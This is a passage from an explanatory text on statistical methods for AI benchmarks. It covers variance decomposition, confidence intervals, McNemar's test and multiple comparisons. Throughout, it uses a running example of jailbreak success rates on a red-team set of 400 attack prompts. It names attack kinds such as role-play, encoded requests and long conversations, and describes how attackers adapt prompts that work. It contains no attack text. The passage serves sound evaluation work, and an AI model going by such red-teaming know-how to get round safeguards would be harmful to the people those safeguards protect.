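Ball and colleagues suggest a more modest reading, in which the usual margin of error is a lower bound. It assumes that the only randomness comes from sampling the items. If there are other sources, such as the wording of the question, the true margin is larger by an unknown amount. This is a good rule of thumb, but it can fail when a benchmark's makers spread its items evenly over many topics, which may make the score steadier than the formula implies.

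Because the standard error is a lower bound, it can count against a claim more easily than it can support one. If a lead could easily be due to luck in the choice of items even under the most favorable assumption, nobody should claim that one model is better in general. Even when a lead is statistically significant, that claim still requires an argument that the items resemble the ones people care about. This is close to Deming's position that statistical significance is no basis for action on future cases, but it still uses the test to rule out general conclusions from gaps as small as Wang's 50 against 52.

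Another option is to state the intended use and weight the items to match. Siska and colleagues hold that the distribution of interest varies by use, so no single average can suit everyone. For example, if 90% of a service's harmful requests are about violent crimes and 10% are about sexual content, Maple and colleagues' rates for plain requests give an expected rate of 0.9 × 1.56% + 0.1 × 20.31%, or 3.4%. With the proportions reversed, the expected rate is 18.4%.

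Reweighting replaces an unspecified population with one that readers can inspect and dispute. It still assumes that the prompts within each category resemble those users will send, and each category here has only 24 prompts. If the intended use puts most of the weight on one category, the precision of the whole estimate depends on that category's 24 prompts. Reweighting also cannot correct for categories missing from the benchmark.

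### Attack prompts

Attackers drop prompts that fail and develop the ones that succeed, which undermines two of these replies. Exchangeability requires that next year's attacks resemble this year's. Suppose attackers discover the 28 prompts that break the new version. If half of all attempts are soon variants of those 28, and the variants always work, the attack success rate rises from 7% to about 54%, even though the model has not changed. The 95% confidence interval from the original test, 4.5% to 9.5%, does not account for this shift in attacks.

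Reweighting works better when the population shifts between known kinds of attack. A developer could recompute the rate each month from logs of what attackers are trying, but could not do this for a technique that nobody has invented yet.

The error bar can still be read as a lower bound on uncertainty. This reading assumes only that uncertainty about future attacks is at least as great as uncertainty about more prompts of the same kind as the 400 in the test, even if future attacks look different. If the apparent improvement might vanish with another batch of prompts from the same writers, the developer has no grounds for claiming that the new version will hold up against attackers who adapt. If the improvement is too large for that, the developer can claim it for attacks of the kind tested, at the time of the test. Deming held that nobody can compute the risk of a wrong decision in an analytic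 problem, and an error bar from last month's attacks does not measure that risk for next year's.

His advice was to choose the test conditions deliberately, using knowledge of the subject to identify those that could make the treatments behave differently. Someone comparing two varieties of wheat might begin with regions of very different climate and rainfall, and someone comparing two drugs might begin with the mildest and most severe cases. A red team could likewise run both versions against role-play prompts, encoded requests and long conversations, and report each result separately. If the new version resists role-play better but encoded requests no better, attackers can get round the improvement by encoding their requests, and a single rate over 400 mixed prompts might not show this.

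## Error bars for the fixed set and for the wider population

One set of results can give two correct error bars, one for the population score and one for the fixed-set score. To calculate both, an evaluator needs to know how much of the variance comes from the choice of prompts and how much from the model's responses.

### Splitting the variance

Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that prompt *i* breaks the model on a single attempt, and let *μ* be the average of *p*ᵢ over the population of prompts. Item variance is the variance of *p*ᵢ, which equals the average of *p*ᵢ² minus *μ*². A single attempt with prompt *i* has variance *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ), and response variance is the average of this quantity, or *μ* minus the average of *p*ᵢ². When the two are added, the average of *p*ᵢ² cancels:

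item variance + response variance = *μ* − *μ*² = *μ*(1 − *μ*)

The right-hand side is the variance of one attempt with a randomly chosen prompt. This is a case of the law of total variance, which Miller applies to benchmark scores of any kind, including those that award partial credit.

Now let a test have *n* items and *K* independent responses to each. Write *I* for item variance and *R* for response variance. Averaging the *K* responses to an item divides *R* by *K* but leaves *I* alone, because asking the same question again does not make it a different question. Averaging over items then divides both by *n*. The standard errors are

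population score: √((*I* + *R*/*K*)/*n*)

fixed-set score: √(*R*/(*nK*))

The fixed-set formula has no *I* because the items could not have been different.

Two hypothetical sets of 400 prompts show how much the two error bars can differ. In set A, 40 prompts always jailbreak the model and 360 never do. In set B, every prompt jailbreaks it 10% of the time. Both sets have an expected score of 10%. The standard errors below are in percentage points.

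| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Item variance | 0.09 | 0 |
| Response variance | 0 | 0.09 |
| Population standard error, 1 response per prompt | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Fixed-set standard error, 1 response per prompt | 0 | 1.5 |
| Population standard error, 10 responses per prompt | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Fixed-set standard error, 10 responses per prompt | 0 | 0.5 |

Rerunning set A gives the same 40 successes every time, so only more prompts, not more responses to the same prompts, would improve the population estimate. In set B the prompts are interchangeable, and all the uncertainty comes from the responses. An attacker who tries each prompt ten times would still break the model on 10% of set A, but on about 65% of set B.

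### Why one response per prompt is not enough

An evaluator who runs each prompt once cannot tell set A from set B. Either could produce 40 successes and 360 failures, and the ordinary formula then gives a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. That is correct for the population score in both cases, provided the prompts can be treated as a sample from that population. For the fixed-set score it is only an upper limit. The true standard error could be anything from 0 to 1.5 points, and one run per prompt is not enough to estimate it.

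A second run of each prompt solves the problem. Two independent responses to prompt *i* both succeed with probability *p*ᵢ², so the share of prompts that succeed twice estimates the average of *p*ᵢ², the quantity that cancelled above. In set A, 40 prompts would succeed twice, and in set B about 4 would. Equivalently, half the share of prompts on which the two responses disagree estimates the response variance.

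In the running example, the developer might rerun the 400 prompts on the old version and again count 40 successes, 28 of them on the same prompts as before. Twelve prompts worked only the first time and 12 only the second, so the two runs disagree on 24 prompts. Response variance is then 24/800, or 0.03, which leaves 0.06 of the total 0.09 as item variance. With both runs averaged, the standard error is 0.6 points for the fixed-set score and 1.4 points for the population score.

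With more than two responses, the evaluator calculates *p*(1 − *p*) from each prompt's observed success rate, multiplies it by *K*/(*K* − 1), and averages over the prompts to get *R*. The formula divides by zero at *K* = 1. The evaluator then subtracts *R*/*K* from the variance of the observed success rates to get the item variance, because those rates would differ by chance even if all the prompts were equally effective.

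Without that correction, variance estimates can be far off. Wang had about 1,000 responses from each model to every question in MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, which was enough to estimate the true variances closely. Uncorrected estimates of the variance for the gap between two models, using five responses per question, had a relative error of about 70%, even when Wang resampled the questions to make a test of 2,000. Adding questions does not help, because the same bias is present in each one.

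### Pooling repeated runs

Five responses to each of 99 questions are not 495 independent results. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the effect of treating them as if they were. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode, whose own judge marked the solutions.

Pooling divides the whole variance by 495, the number of responses. This is right for response variance, but item variance should be divided by 99, the number of problems, for the population score and left out for the fixed-set score. As a result, among the 14 models with comparable settings, the median pooled interval was 2.05 times too narrow for new problems and 1.96 times too wide for the fixed set. Ye cites this result as evidence that the two scores need different methods.

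For GPT-4.1, which scored 59.6%, the widths of the 95% intervals were:

| Method | Width in percentage points |
|---|---:|
| Fixed-set score | 4.1 |
| All 495 runs pooled | 8.6 |
| Population score | 18.2 |

In simulated data resembling the results of another model, Qwen-Plus, the pooled 95% interval contained the population score only 66.6% of the time. It contained the fixed-set score every time, so it was wider than a 95% interval for that score needs to be.

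The choice of target affected what could be concluded from the leaderboard. With error bars for the population, Zhou and colleagues could not distinguish between the models in 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs. They concede that treating the problems as a sample is an idealisation, because they took the most recent ones.

### NIST's report and mixed models

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026) makes the same distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. NIST published the report in February 2026 as AI 800-3. It evaluates 22 models on the benchmarks GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and the multilingual Global-MMLU Lite.

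On GPQA-Diamond, NIST found that the usual standard error gives much wider intervals than necessary for benchmark accuracy. The same standard error is valid for generalized accuracy, though evaluators can get narrower intervals by running more trials per question.

The extra term for the choice of questions explains why some pairs of models on GPQA-Diamond may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The reverse cannot happen if both error bars come from the formulas above, because that term is never negative.

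NIST mainly proposes using generalized linear mixed models, which are standard in other fields but which AI evaluators seldom use. In a typical model, the log-odds of a correct answer (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) is the sum of a term for the AI system's ability and a term for how easy the question is. The analyst assumes that the easiness terms follow a bell curve and fits the whole model at once. When the assumptions held, NIST's mixed models gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from simple averages, with narrower intervals.

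They also estimate each question's difficulty, which can expose faulty questions. On GPQA-Diamond, the chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models.

The extra precision depends on extra assumptions. NIST points out that mixed models offer some ways to check these, but jailbreak data could violate them badly. In set A, a prompt that always works has infinite log-odds and one that never works has log-odds of minus infinity, so no bell curve fits. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, also found that results on a mathematics benchmark and a tool-use benchmark varied more than a model with only ability and difficulty terms predicted. Adding a parameter for the excess variation improved the fit markedly. The ranking of the systems hardly changed,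 but standard approaches had substantially understated the uncertainty.

### Which kind of variance is larger

Most of the variance in the scores that Zhou and colleagues measured was item variance. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so reruns could remove little response variance. Even unlimited reruns would have narrowed the population interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one.

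Wang reports what looks like the opposite, that response variance usually exceeds item variance. But Wang was measuring the gap between two models on the same questions. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, so much of the item variance cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The randomness in the two models' responses is independent, so their response variances add.

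Two versions of a model might each have an item variance of 0.06 and a response variance of 0.03, as in the rerun example, with a correlation of 0.9 between their success probabilities across prompts. The gap between them then has an item variance of 2 × 0.06 × (1 − 0.9), or 0.012, and a response variance of 2 × 0.03, or 0.06. Item variance is twice the response variance for either version alone, but only a fifth of it for the gap.

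On MATH500, Wang found that the part of the standard error due to the choice of questions was typically less than half the part due to responses. It was about one sixth for two training runs that started from the same model and were tested on the software-engineering benchmark SWE-bench Verified. With one response per question, the gap between those runs was 1.7 standard errors, which was not significant. Averaging results over five consecutive saved versions from each run raised the gap to 3.5 standard errors. A developer comparing two closely related versions of a model may therefore learn a lot from running the benchmark repeatedly, even where doing so would barely improve the error bar on either version's own score.

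Wang found that the pattern depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, response variance was larger than item variance at a temperature of 0.8 but smaller at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. Zhou and colleagues used 0.3, which may partly explain why they saw so little response variance. All of Wang's data come from tests of whether answers are correct, so they do not establish that jailbreak rates behave the same way.

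The CRUXEval result suggests that lowering the temperature is a poor way to shrink error bars. Miller had already warned against it, with an example in which a model answers true-or-false questions and its probability of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Item variance is 1/12 and response variance is 1/6. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so each probability becomes 0 or 1. Response variance disappears, but item variance rises to 1/4, leaving the total unchanged. Repeating each question could have reduced the response variance, but it cannot reduce the item variance. In another of Miller's examples, lowering the temperature also raises the expected score from 67% to 75%, so the test no longer measures the model that people will use.

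How often to repeat each prompt depends on the target. For the fixed-set score, more responses are the only way to improve precision, because the list of prompts cannot grow. For the population score, new prompts are better if they are cheap. Zhou and colleagues calculate that the most precise design for a given budget has

*K* = √((*R*/*I*) × (cost of a new item/cost of a response))

The best *K* is 5 for the variances in the rerun example (0.03 and 0.06) if writing and checking a prompt costs 50 times as much as generating a response. Precision changes slowly around the optimum, so a rough estimate of the costs is enough. *R* and *I* aren't known in advance, so Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs.

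### Fixed-set questions about more than the average

Sets A and B have the same average but would worry a developer for different reasons. A developer can distinguish such cases with the intervals Ye published in November 2026, which cover features of a fixed benchmark such as the share of items on which a model succeeds at least half the time, or the average chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries.

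The method starts with every possible distribution of success probabilities across the items. For each one, it calculates how many items should show at least one success, at least two, and so on, and how much those counts would vary if the evaluator reran the same items. It discards any distribution whose predictions are too far from the observed counts. The interval runs from the lowest to the highest value of the quantity of interest under the remaining distributions.

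Leaving out item variance greatly reduces the variance when most probabilities are close to 0 or 1. On a distribution that Ye fitted to real results, with 128 runs per item, the variance of a typical count was about 6% of what it would be if the items were drawn at random. The intervals have at least 95% coverage for any number of items and runs, and this guarantee holds for many questions at once.

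That guarantee makes Ye's intervals conservative. In Ye's simulations, the condition that ensures coverage failed in at most 0.2% of trials, although the method allows 5%. The main rival, AMARI, relies on a large-sample approximation and handles one question at a time. Ye's intervals were typically about 31% wider than AMARI's with 32 runs per item, about the same width with 128, and 37% narrower with 512. When Ye resampled real model results, Ye's intervals were wider than AMARI's at both 32 and 128 runs. The guarantee is therefore a stronger reason to use Ye's method than its precision. An evaluator who wants only the average score can use the simpler fixed-set formula.

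Some quantities can't be given a useful upper limit from the data. One model in Ye's data solved 89.1% of 1,060 mathematics problems at least once in 128 tries. The interval for the share it could ever solve runs from 89.1% to 100%, because a problem it failed 128 times might still have a small chance of success. Similarly, a jailbreak prompt that has not worked yet might still have a small chance of working.

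### Small test sets

A 95% interval calculated by adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of tests with known success rates to check how well this works on small benchmarks. With 100 items, the interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer items. The interval can also extend below 0% or above 100%, and it shrinks to zero width if every result is the same.

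Bowyer and colleagues drew their true rates evenly from 0% to 100%, but jailbreak rates are often low, which makes the problem worse. If an attack's true success rate is 5% and the evaluator tries 40 prompts, the usual interval contains 5% only about 87% of the time. Most of the failures happen when no prompt succeeds.

One remedy is the Wilson interval. The usual method calculates the standard error from the observed rate, which is what goes wrong when that rate happens to be very low. Wilson's method tries each possible true rate, calculates the standard error that rate would imply, and keeps the rate if the observed result is within 1.96 of those standard errors. For an observed rate *p* and *z* = 1.96, the interval is

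(*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

In the example with a true rate of 5% and 40 prompts, it contains the true rate about 95% of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After *s* successes in *n* attempts, the revised distribution is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + *s* and 1 + *n* − *s*, and the interval covers its middle 95%. A third method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary. If 2 of 40 prompts succeed, the results are:

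| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---:|
| Usual formula | −1.8% to 11.8% |
| Wilson | 1.4% to 16.5% |
| Bayesian | 1.5% to 16.5% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.6% to 16.9% |

The upper end of the interval matters most for safety, and the usual formula puts it nearly 5 points too low. With 40 successes in 400, the choice of formula hardly matters, since the usual interval is 7.1% to 12.9% and Wilson's is 7.4% to 13.3%.

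Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a sample size above which the usual formula becomes safe, because it depends on the data. Wang thinks that with 100 questions the errors are significant only in the tails of the distribution. But the Wilson interval takes no more work, so there is little reason to risk using the usual formula. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also recommends the Wilson interval for a single pass-or-fail rate, after simulating tests with 15 to 100 items. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items. These intervals are calculated by repeatedly resampling the observed results to see how much the average moves. In both sets of simulations, most versions were overconfident on small samples.

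All three alternatives treat the results as independent draws with one response per item, so they suit the population score. For the fixed-set score they are generally wider than necessary, and applying them to every response from repeated runs would repeat the pooling error. There is less evidence about what to do with few items and several responses to each. Zhou and colleagues simulated a bootstrap that resamples problems first and then runs within each problem. With 99 problems, its interval contained the population score in 94.9% to 95.6% of trials. This was partly luck, because the method counts some of the response variance twice, which roughly offset the bootstrap's usual tendency to produce intervals that are too narrow. Their fixed-set interval contained its score slightly too rarely, in 91.3% to 94.5% of trials. Arawjo's software includes a version of the Wilson interval for repeated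 runs, but Arawjo has left its validation to future work.

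## Comparing two models on the same items

The p-value for the drop from 40 successful attacks to 28 is 0.13 with one standard test and between 0.02 and 0.04 with several others. The results differ because the tests are based on different assumptions about what could have varied.

### Unpaired and paired differences

The two-proportion test assumes that each version faced its own independent random sample of prompts. If both versions have the same true rate, the best estimate of it is 68 successes in 800 attempts, or 8.5%. The standard error of the gap is then

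√(0.085 × 0.915 × (1/400 + 1/400)) = 0.0197

The observed gap of 0.03 is 1.52 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.13. This test would be appropriate if two laboratories had each drawn their own 400 prompts from the same source. It is also the only option when developers publish just total scores, which is one reason Miller urges them to report differences and correlations between models too.

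Both versions were tested on the same prompts, so a paired analysis is possible. Each prompt scores 1 if it jailbroke only the old version, −1 if it jailbroke only the new one, and 0 if the outcome was the same. The average is again 0.03. The variance of these scores is 28/400 − 0.03², or 0.0691, so the standard error is √(0.0691/400), or 1.3 percentage points. The gap is now 2.28 standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.02. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 5.6 points, compared with −0.9 to 6.9 for the unpaired analysis.

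Pairing helps because the versions tend to fail on the same prompts. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance:

0.0900 + 0.0651 − 2 × 0.0430 = 0.0691

Twenty prompts broke both versions, whereas only about 3 would have if the versions' failures were unrelated. Without pairing, the developer would need about 2.2 times as many prompts for each version for the same precision. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found a similar ratio in real data. Across 40 comparisons between language models, the unpaired formula typically required 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one.

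### McNemar's test

McNemar's test excludes the 372 prompts with the same outcome on both versions and uses only the 28 discordant ones, where the outcomes differ. If neither version is safer, each discordant prompt is equally likely to favour either version. The exact p-value is therefore the probability that 28 fair coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 20 to 8, which is 0.036.

A large-sample version squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their sum. Here that gives (20 − 8)²/28 = 5.14, for a p-value of 0.023. A common correction for counts being whole numbers raises the p-value to 0.038. In Kotawala's simulations with 500 items, all these variants had false-positive rates within about one percentage point of the intended 5%, while the exact and corrected versions had slightly less power. The choice matters only when the p-value is near the cut-off. On HellaSwag,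 a test of common-sense reasoning with 10,042 questions, Kotawala found that a 0.46-point gap between two models was significant by the large-sample test (p = 0.049) but not by the exact one (p = 0.054). Evaluators should therefore pick a version before they see the results.

The same two totals can give very different answers, depending on how many prompts broke both versions:

| Broke both | Broke only the old version | Broke only the new version | Exact p-value |
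|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 28 | 12 | 0 | 0.0005 |
| 20 | 20 | 8 | 0.036 |
| 3 | 37 | 25 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 40 | 28 | 0.18 |

The unpaired test gives a p-value of 0.13 in every row. In the first row, the new version fixed 12 weaknesses and introduced none. In the last row, it fixed all 40 and introduced 28 others, which looks much more like exchanging one set of weaknesses for another.

With five or fewer discordant prompts, the exact test cannot reach the 5% level. Even if all five favour the new version, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625. If there are six and all favour the new version, it is 0.031. The size of the benchmark makes no difference, because the test ignores prompts on which the models agree. Two very safe models might disagree on only five of 10,000 prompts, and the result still could not be significant at the 5% level.

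### Resampling and swapping

Two other tests replace the formula with simulation. Riezler and Hagmann set out both step by step in a tutorial on evaluating machine-learning systems.

The item bootstrap draws 400 prompts at random from the original 400, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps the two versions' results for each prompt together and recalculates the gap. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the gap might vary with a different batch of prompts. In the running example, the standard deviation of the resampled gaps is 1.3 points, the same as in the paired formula. To get a p-value, the analyst shifts the resampled gaps to centre on zero, then calculates the proportion that are at least 3 points from zero in either direction.

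The bootstrap treats the items as a stand-in for the population, so it suits claims about similar prompts. Riezler and Hagmann warn that if the items do not represent the population, it produces more false positives and false negatives than a test based on swapping. The bootstrap also understates uncertainty when few prompts are discordant. Suppose 4 of the 400 prompts broke only the old version and none broke only the new one. About 1.8% of resamples would omit all four, so a 95% interval that cuts off the lowest 2.5% of the resampled gaps would exclude zero, even though the exact p-value is 0.125.

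In the swap test, we toss a coin for each prompt and, on heads, exchange the two versions' results. The p-value is the share of such shuffles that produce a gap at least as large as the real one, in either direction. Swapping changes nothing on the 372 prompts where the results agree, and on the other 28 it reverses which version did better. For pass-or-fail results, the swap test is therefore the same as McNemar's exact test, and the p-value is again 0.036. Unlike McNemar's test, it also works for graded scores, such as a judge's rating of harm from 1 to 10.

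### Two null hypotheses

"No difference between the versions" can mean two things. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that prompt *i* breaks the old version on one attempt, and *q*ᵢ the probability that it breaks the new one. The sharp null hypothesis is that *p*ᵢ = *q*ᵢ for every prompt. The average null hypothesis is only that *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ have the same average across prompts. The average null can be true when the sharp null is false, for example if the new version resists role-play better but encoded requests worse, and these changes cancel out in the average.

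McNemar's exact test is valid for the sharp null on a fixed list of prompts. Prompt *i* breaks only the old version with probability *p*ᵢ(1 − *q*ᵢ) and only the new one with probability *q*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ). If *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are equal, so are these two probabilities, and a discordant prompt is equally likely to have broken either version. The prompts need not be a random sample, because the randomness comes from the models' sampled responses, which the test assumes are independent of each other.

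The average null on a fixed list is different. The large-sample test uses the number of discordant prompts as its estimate of the variance of the difference in counts (20 − 8 in the example). For one prompt, the expected contribution to that estimate is

*p*ᵢ(1 − *q*ᵢ) + *q*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)

but the true response variance is

*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) + *q*ᵢ(1 − *q*ᵢ)

Subtracting the second from the first leaves *p*ᵢ² + *q*ᵢ² − 2*p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ, or (*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ)². On average, the test therefore overstates the variance by the sum of (*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ)² over all items. This sum is never negative, so the test is conservative, meaning it rejects a true average null less often than it should.

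The effect can be large. Suppose 20 prompts jailbreak the old version 90% of the time and the new one 10% of the time, another 20 do the reverse, and the rest never work. The two versions then have the same average jailbreak rate. The test's estimate of the variance of the difference in successful jailbreaks would average 32.8, but the true variance is 7.2. A significant result would need a difference of about 11 jailbreaks, which is more than four true standard deviations, so the test would almost never reject the null hypothesis.

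In the running example the excess may be small. The rerun in the previous section gave an estimated response variance of 0.03 for the old version. If the new version's is the same, the variance of the difference in counts is 400 × 0.06, or 24, compared with the test's 28. The gap is then 2.45 standard errors instead of 2.27, and the p-value is 0.014. Two runs of the old version also disagreed with each other on 24 prompts, so a rerun alone can be expected to produce nearly as many changes as the 28 between versions. The evidence of improvement comes from how unevenly those 28 changes split between the two directions.

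Repeated runs make this correction possible. *Estimation uncertainty in repeated finite populations* (Sancibrián, 2024) covers a more general setting, in which researchers observe a whole population but measure it noisily. It shows that conventional standard errors are usually too large in this setting and uses repeated measurements to correct them.

If the 400 prompts are a sample, the excess is the item variance of the gap rather than an error, and a claim about similar prompts has to include it. The distinction between the two null hypotheses also no longer matters for pass-or-fail results. Each version's population rate is the probability that a randomly drawn prompt breaks both versions plus the probability that it breaks only that version. Equal rates therefore mean that a randomly drawn discordant prompt is equally likely to favour either version, so McNemar's exact test is also an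 exact test of equal population rates.

Kotawala assumes a population of prompts and says that without one, the gap is a fixed quantity and needs no hypothesis test. This is true of deterministic outputs but not of sampled answers. For example, Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested in *SUDOBENCH* whether AI agents act on authorised requests and refuse unauthorised ones. They used 135 pairs of scenarios and ran each scenario once per condition. An agent passed a pair only if it got both halves right. Without any information about authorisation, the two halves were identical to the agent, so it could pass only by answering the same input in two different ways. Agents still passed 5.8% of pairs in this condition, compared with 49% when they had full information. The exact McNemar tests that Siu and colleagues ran can support a claim about these 135 pairs without any assumption about where the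 pairs came from.

### Shuffling without random assignment

The swap test uses arithmetic from randomised experiments, in which treatments are actually assigned at random. Vanhove (2025), in *The population model and the randomisation model of statistical inference*, gives an invented example with 27 participants, split into groups of 12 and 15. Each participant has two fixed potential outcomes, one for each treatment, and the assignment determines which one the researcher sees. Under the sharp null the two are equal, so the researcher can calculate the result for any of the 17,383,860 possible assignments. A random selection of these gives a p-value of 0.12 for the difference in means. The test needs no population, but its conclusion covers only those 27 people. Vanhove holds that any generalisation beyond them has to come from subject-matter knowledge.

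Zhang and Zhao (2022), in *What is a randomization test?*, reserve the term "randomization test" for tests that rely on a physical act of randomisation. They call the same calculation without one a quasi-randomization test, which needs the further assumption that the shuffled things are exchangeable. They illustrate the difference with a hospital trial that withdrew weekend services from six wards, one each month, in random order. Shuffling only the order of the wards gave a p-value of 0.083 for the raw difference in length of stay. Shuffling patients' admission months or wards, which nobody had randomised, gave p-values that rounded to zero, but those shuffles were hard to defend because wards have different specialties and some illnesses are seasonal.

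By this definition, swapping two models' results is a quasi-randomization test, but its assumption is easy to defend when answers are sampled. Under the sharp null, the two responses to a prompt are independent draws with the same chance of success, so exchanging them doesn't change their joint distribution. This requires the evaluator to treat both versions alike. If the judge was updated between the two runs, a small p-value might reflect the new judge. Randomly sending each prompt to only one version would not improve the test, because it would discard half of the outcomes the evaluator could observe. Random assignment is more useful when human attackers can use what they learned from one version against the other.

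Deterministic outputs involve no chance mechanism. Freedman and Lane (1983), in *A Nonstochastic Interpretation of Reported Significance Levels*, offered a way to interpret p-values without one. A companion report, *Significance Testing in a Nonstochastic Setting*, applies it to graduate admissions at a large Berkeley department in 1973–74. The data covered all the applicants, and nobody could rerun that year's admissions. The department accepted 54 of 191 men (28%) and 94 of 393 women (24%), and the usual test gives a p-value of 0.26.

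But one could also divide the same 584 people by handedness, say, or by the first letter of their surnames. About a quarter of all possible divisions would produce a larger disparity than the division by sex. Freedman and Lane treat the p-value as "simply a descriptive statistic" that shows where the division by sex falls among the others. A large value suggests that the disparity is unremarkable, and a small one suggests that it is worth investigating. Vokey (1998), in *Statistics without probability*, similarly interprets significance as how typical a result is.

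For the jailbreak test, there are about 268 million ways to swap or keep the two models' results on the 28 discordant prompts, and 3.6% of them give a gap of at least 12. That percentage describes the table and doesn't depend on assumptions about populations. Freedman and Lane did not mean to create a formal test, according to *Covariate-adjusted Fisher randomization tests for the average treatment effect* (2020), although their procedure has since become standard in regression.

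Zhao objects to this reading in *Discussion on (quasi-)randomization inference*, an email exchange with the statistician Hyunseung Kang. Such data don't define a natural set of probabilities, so anyone who draws a practical conclusion from the shuffles must first persuade others that they are a reasonable model, which isn't necessary with real randomisation. Kang prefers to think of the shuffles as a control group of numbers and suggests calling the procedure a "test of unusualness". Zhao allows that an expert's belief in exchangeability might justify the procedure, which would then be close to Bayesian reasoning.

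The objection seems stronger for benchmarks than for admissions. Applicants can actually be divided by handedness, but a shuffle that takes the old version's result on one prompt and the new version's on the next doesn't correspond to any model anyone has built. With deterministic outputs, the 3.6% is mostly another way of expressing how lopsided a 20 to 8 split is.

### Many comparisons at once

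With 40 independent comparisons between equally good models, a cut-off of 0.05 gives an 87% chance of at least one false positive. The Bonferroni correction divides the cut-off by the number of comparisons. Holm's method, which is less strict, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/40, the next with 0.05/39, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its cut-off. Both methods keep the chance of any false positive to 5% or less.

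If the developer in the running example had tried two new versions and reported the better one, the Bonferroni correction would require a p-value of 0.025 or less. The exact test gives 0.036, so the result would not be significant. Trying several tests on one comparison and reporting the smallest p-value is the same mistake.

Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed published scores for nine models on MMLU's 14,042 questions. After Holm's correction for the 36 pairwise comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. Those gaps were between 0.8 and 1.3 points, and each would have been significant without the correction, with a p-value of about 0.02 or 0.03 by the ordinary unpaired formula. Chandrahas had only total scores and so could not run a paired analysis, which might have found some of the three gaps significant.

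Kotawala did have the results for each question, and asked whether benchmarks are large enough to resolve the gaps that leaderboards display. A gap counts as resolved if a benchmark of that size would detect a true difference that large at least 80% of the time. The data were 40 comparisons among five small open models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, and the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with 12,032 questions. The number of unresolved gaps depended on what the analysis allowed for:

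| Analysis | Open LLM Leaderboard, of 40 | MMLU-Pro, of 9 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Paired test | 11 | 4 |
| With correction for multiple comparisons | 14 | 4 |
| With allowance for repeated checking as results arrive | 14 | 5 |
| With allowance for correlation within subjects | – | 6 |

In the simple paired analysis of the Open LLM Leaderboard, no gap of 2 points or less was statistically significant, and every gap above 5 points was.

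The threshold for calling a gap resolved is stricter than the usual one for significance. A resolved gap must be at least 2.8 standard errors, equivalent to a p-value of about 0.005. The gap in the running example is 2.28 standard errors, so it is significant but unresolved. Kotawala's counts therefore show how often a benchmark is too small to resolve the observed gap, without establishing that 11 of the 40 differences are noise.

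Clustering had the most striking effect on the fourth and fifth models on MMLU-Pro. They were 6.6 points apart, and 432 independent questions would have been enough to resolve that gap. But much of the gap came from particular subjects, so treating the questions within each subject as related raised the requirement to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains. The result depends on how the analyst groups the questions. Splitting each of the 14 subjects in half left five of the nine gaps unresolved, and grouping by difficulty left all nine unresolved. The correction also treats the 14 subjects as a sample of possible subjects, so someone interested in exactly these 14 has no reason to apply it.

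### Matching the test to the claim

Each of these tests compares two finished models, so none of them tests a claim about training methods. In a machine translation example from Riezler and Hagmann, two ways of fine-tuning a system on human feedback beat the original on very long sentences (p < 0.001) when the researchers trained each with three random seeds. When they also varied the learning rate and other settings, for 768 trained models per method, no difference was significant. Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025) likewise found in *Beyond statistical significance* that analysts substantially underestimate how much results would vary in a replication unless they allow for variation in both the models and the data. A developer who wants to credit the training method for the drop from 40 to 28 would need to train more than one model with it.

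For claims about the two finished versions, the choice is simpler:

| Claim | Method | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| The new version does better on these items, and answers are deterministic | Count; no test | Exactly 12 fewer successful attacks, or 3 points |
| The new version does better on these items, and answers are sampled | One run: McNemar's exact test, conservative for averages. Several runs: the gap with its fixed-set standard error | p = 0.036 from one run |
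| The new version does better on similar items | McNemar's exact test and a paired confidence interval, with clustering if items are related | p = 0.036; gap of 0.4 to 5.6 points if prompts are independent |

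## How many attack prompts detect a change in jailbreak rate

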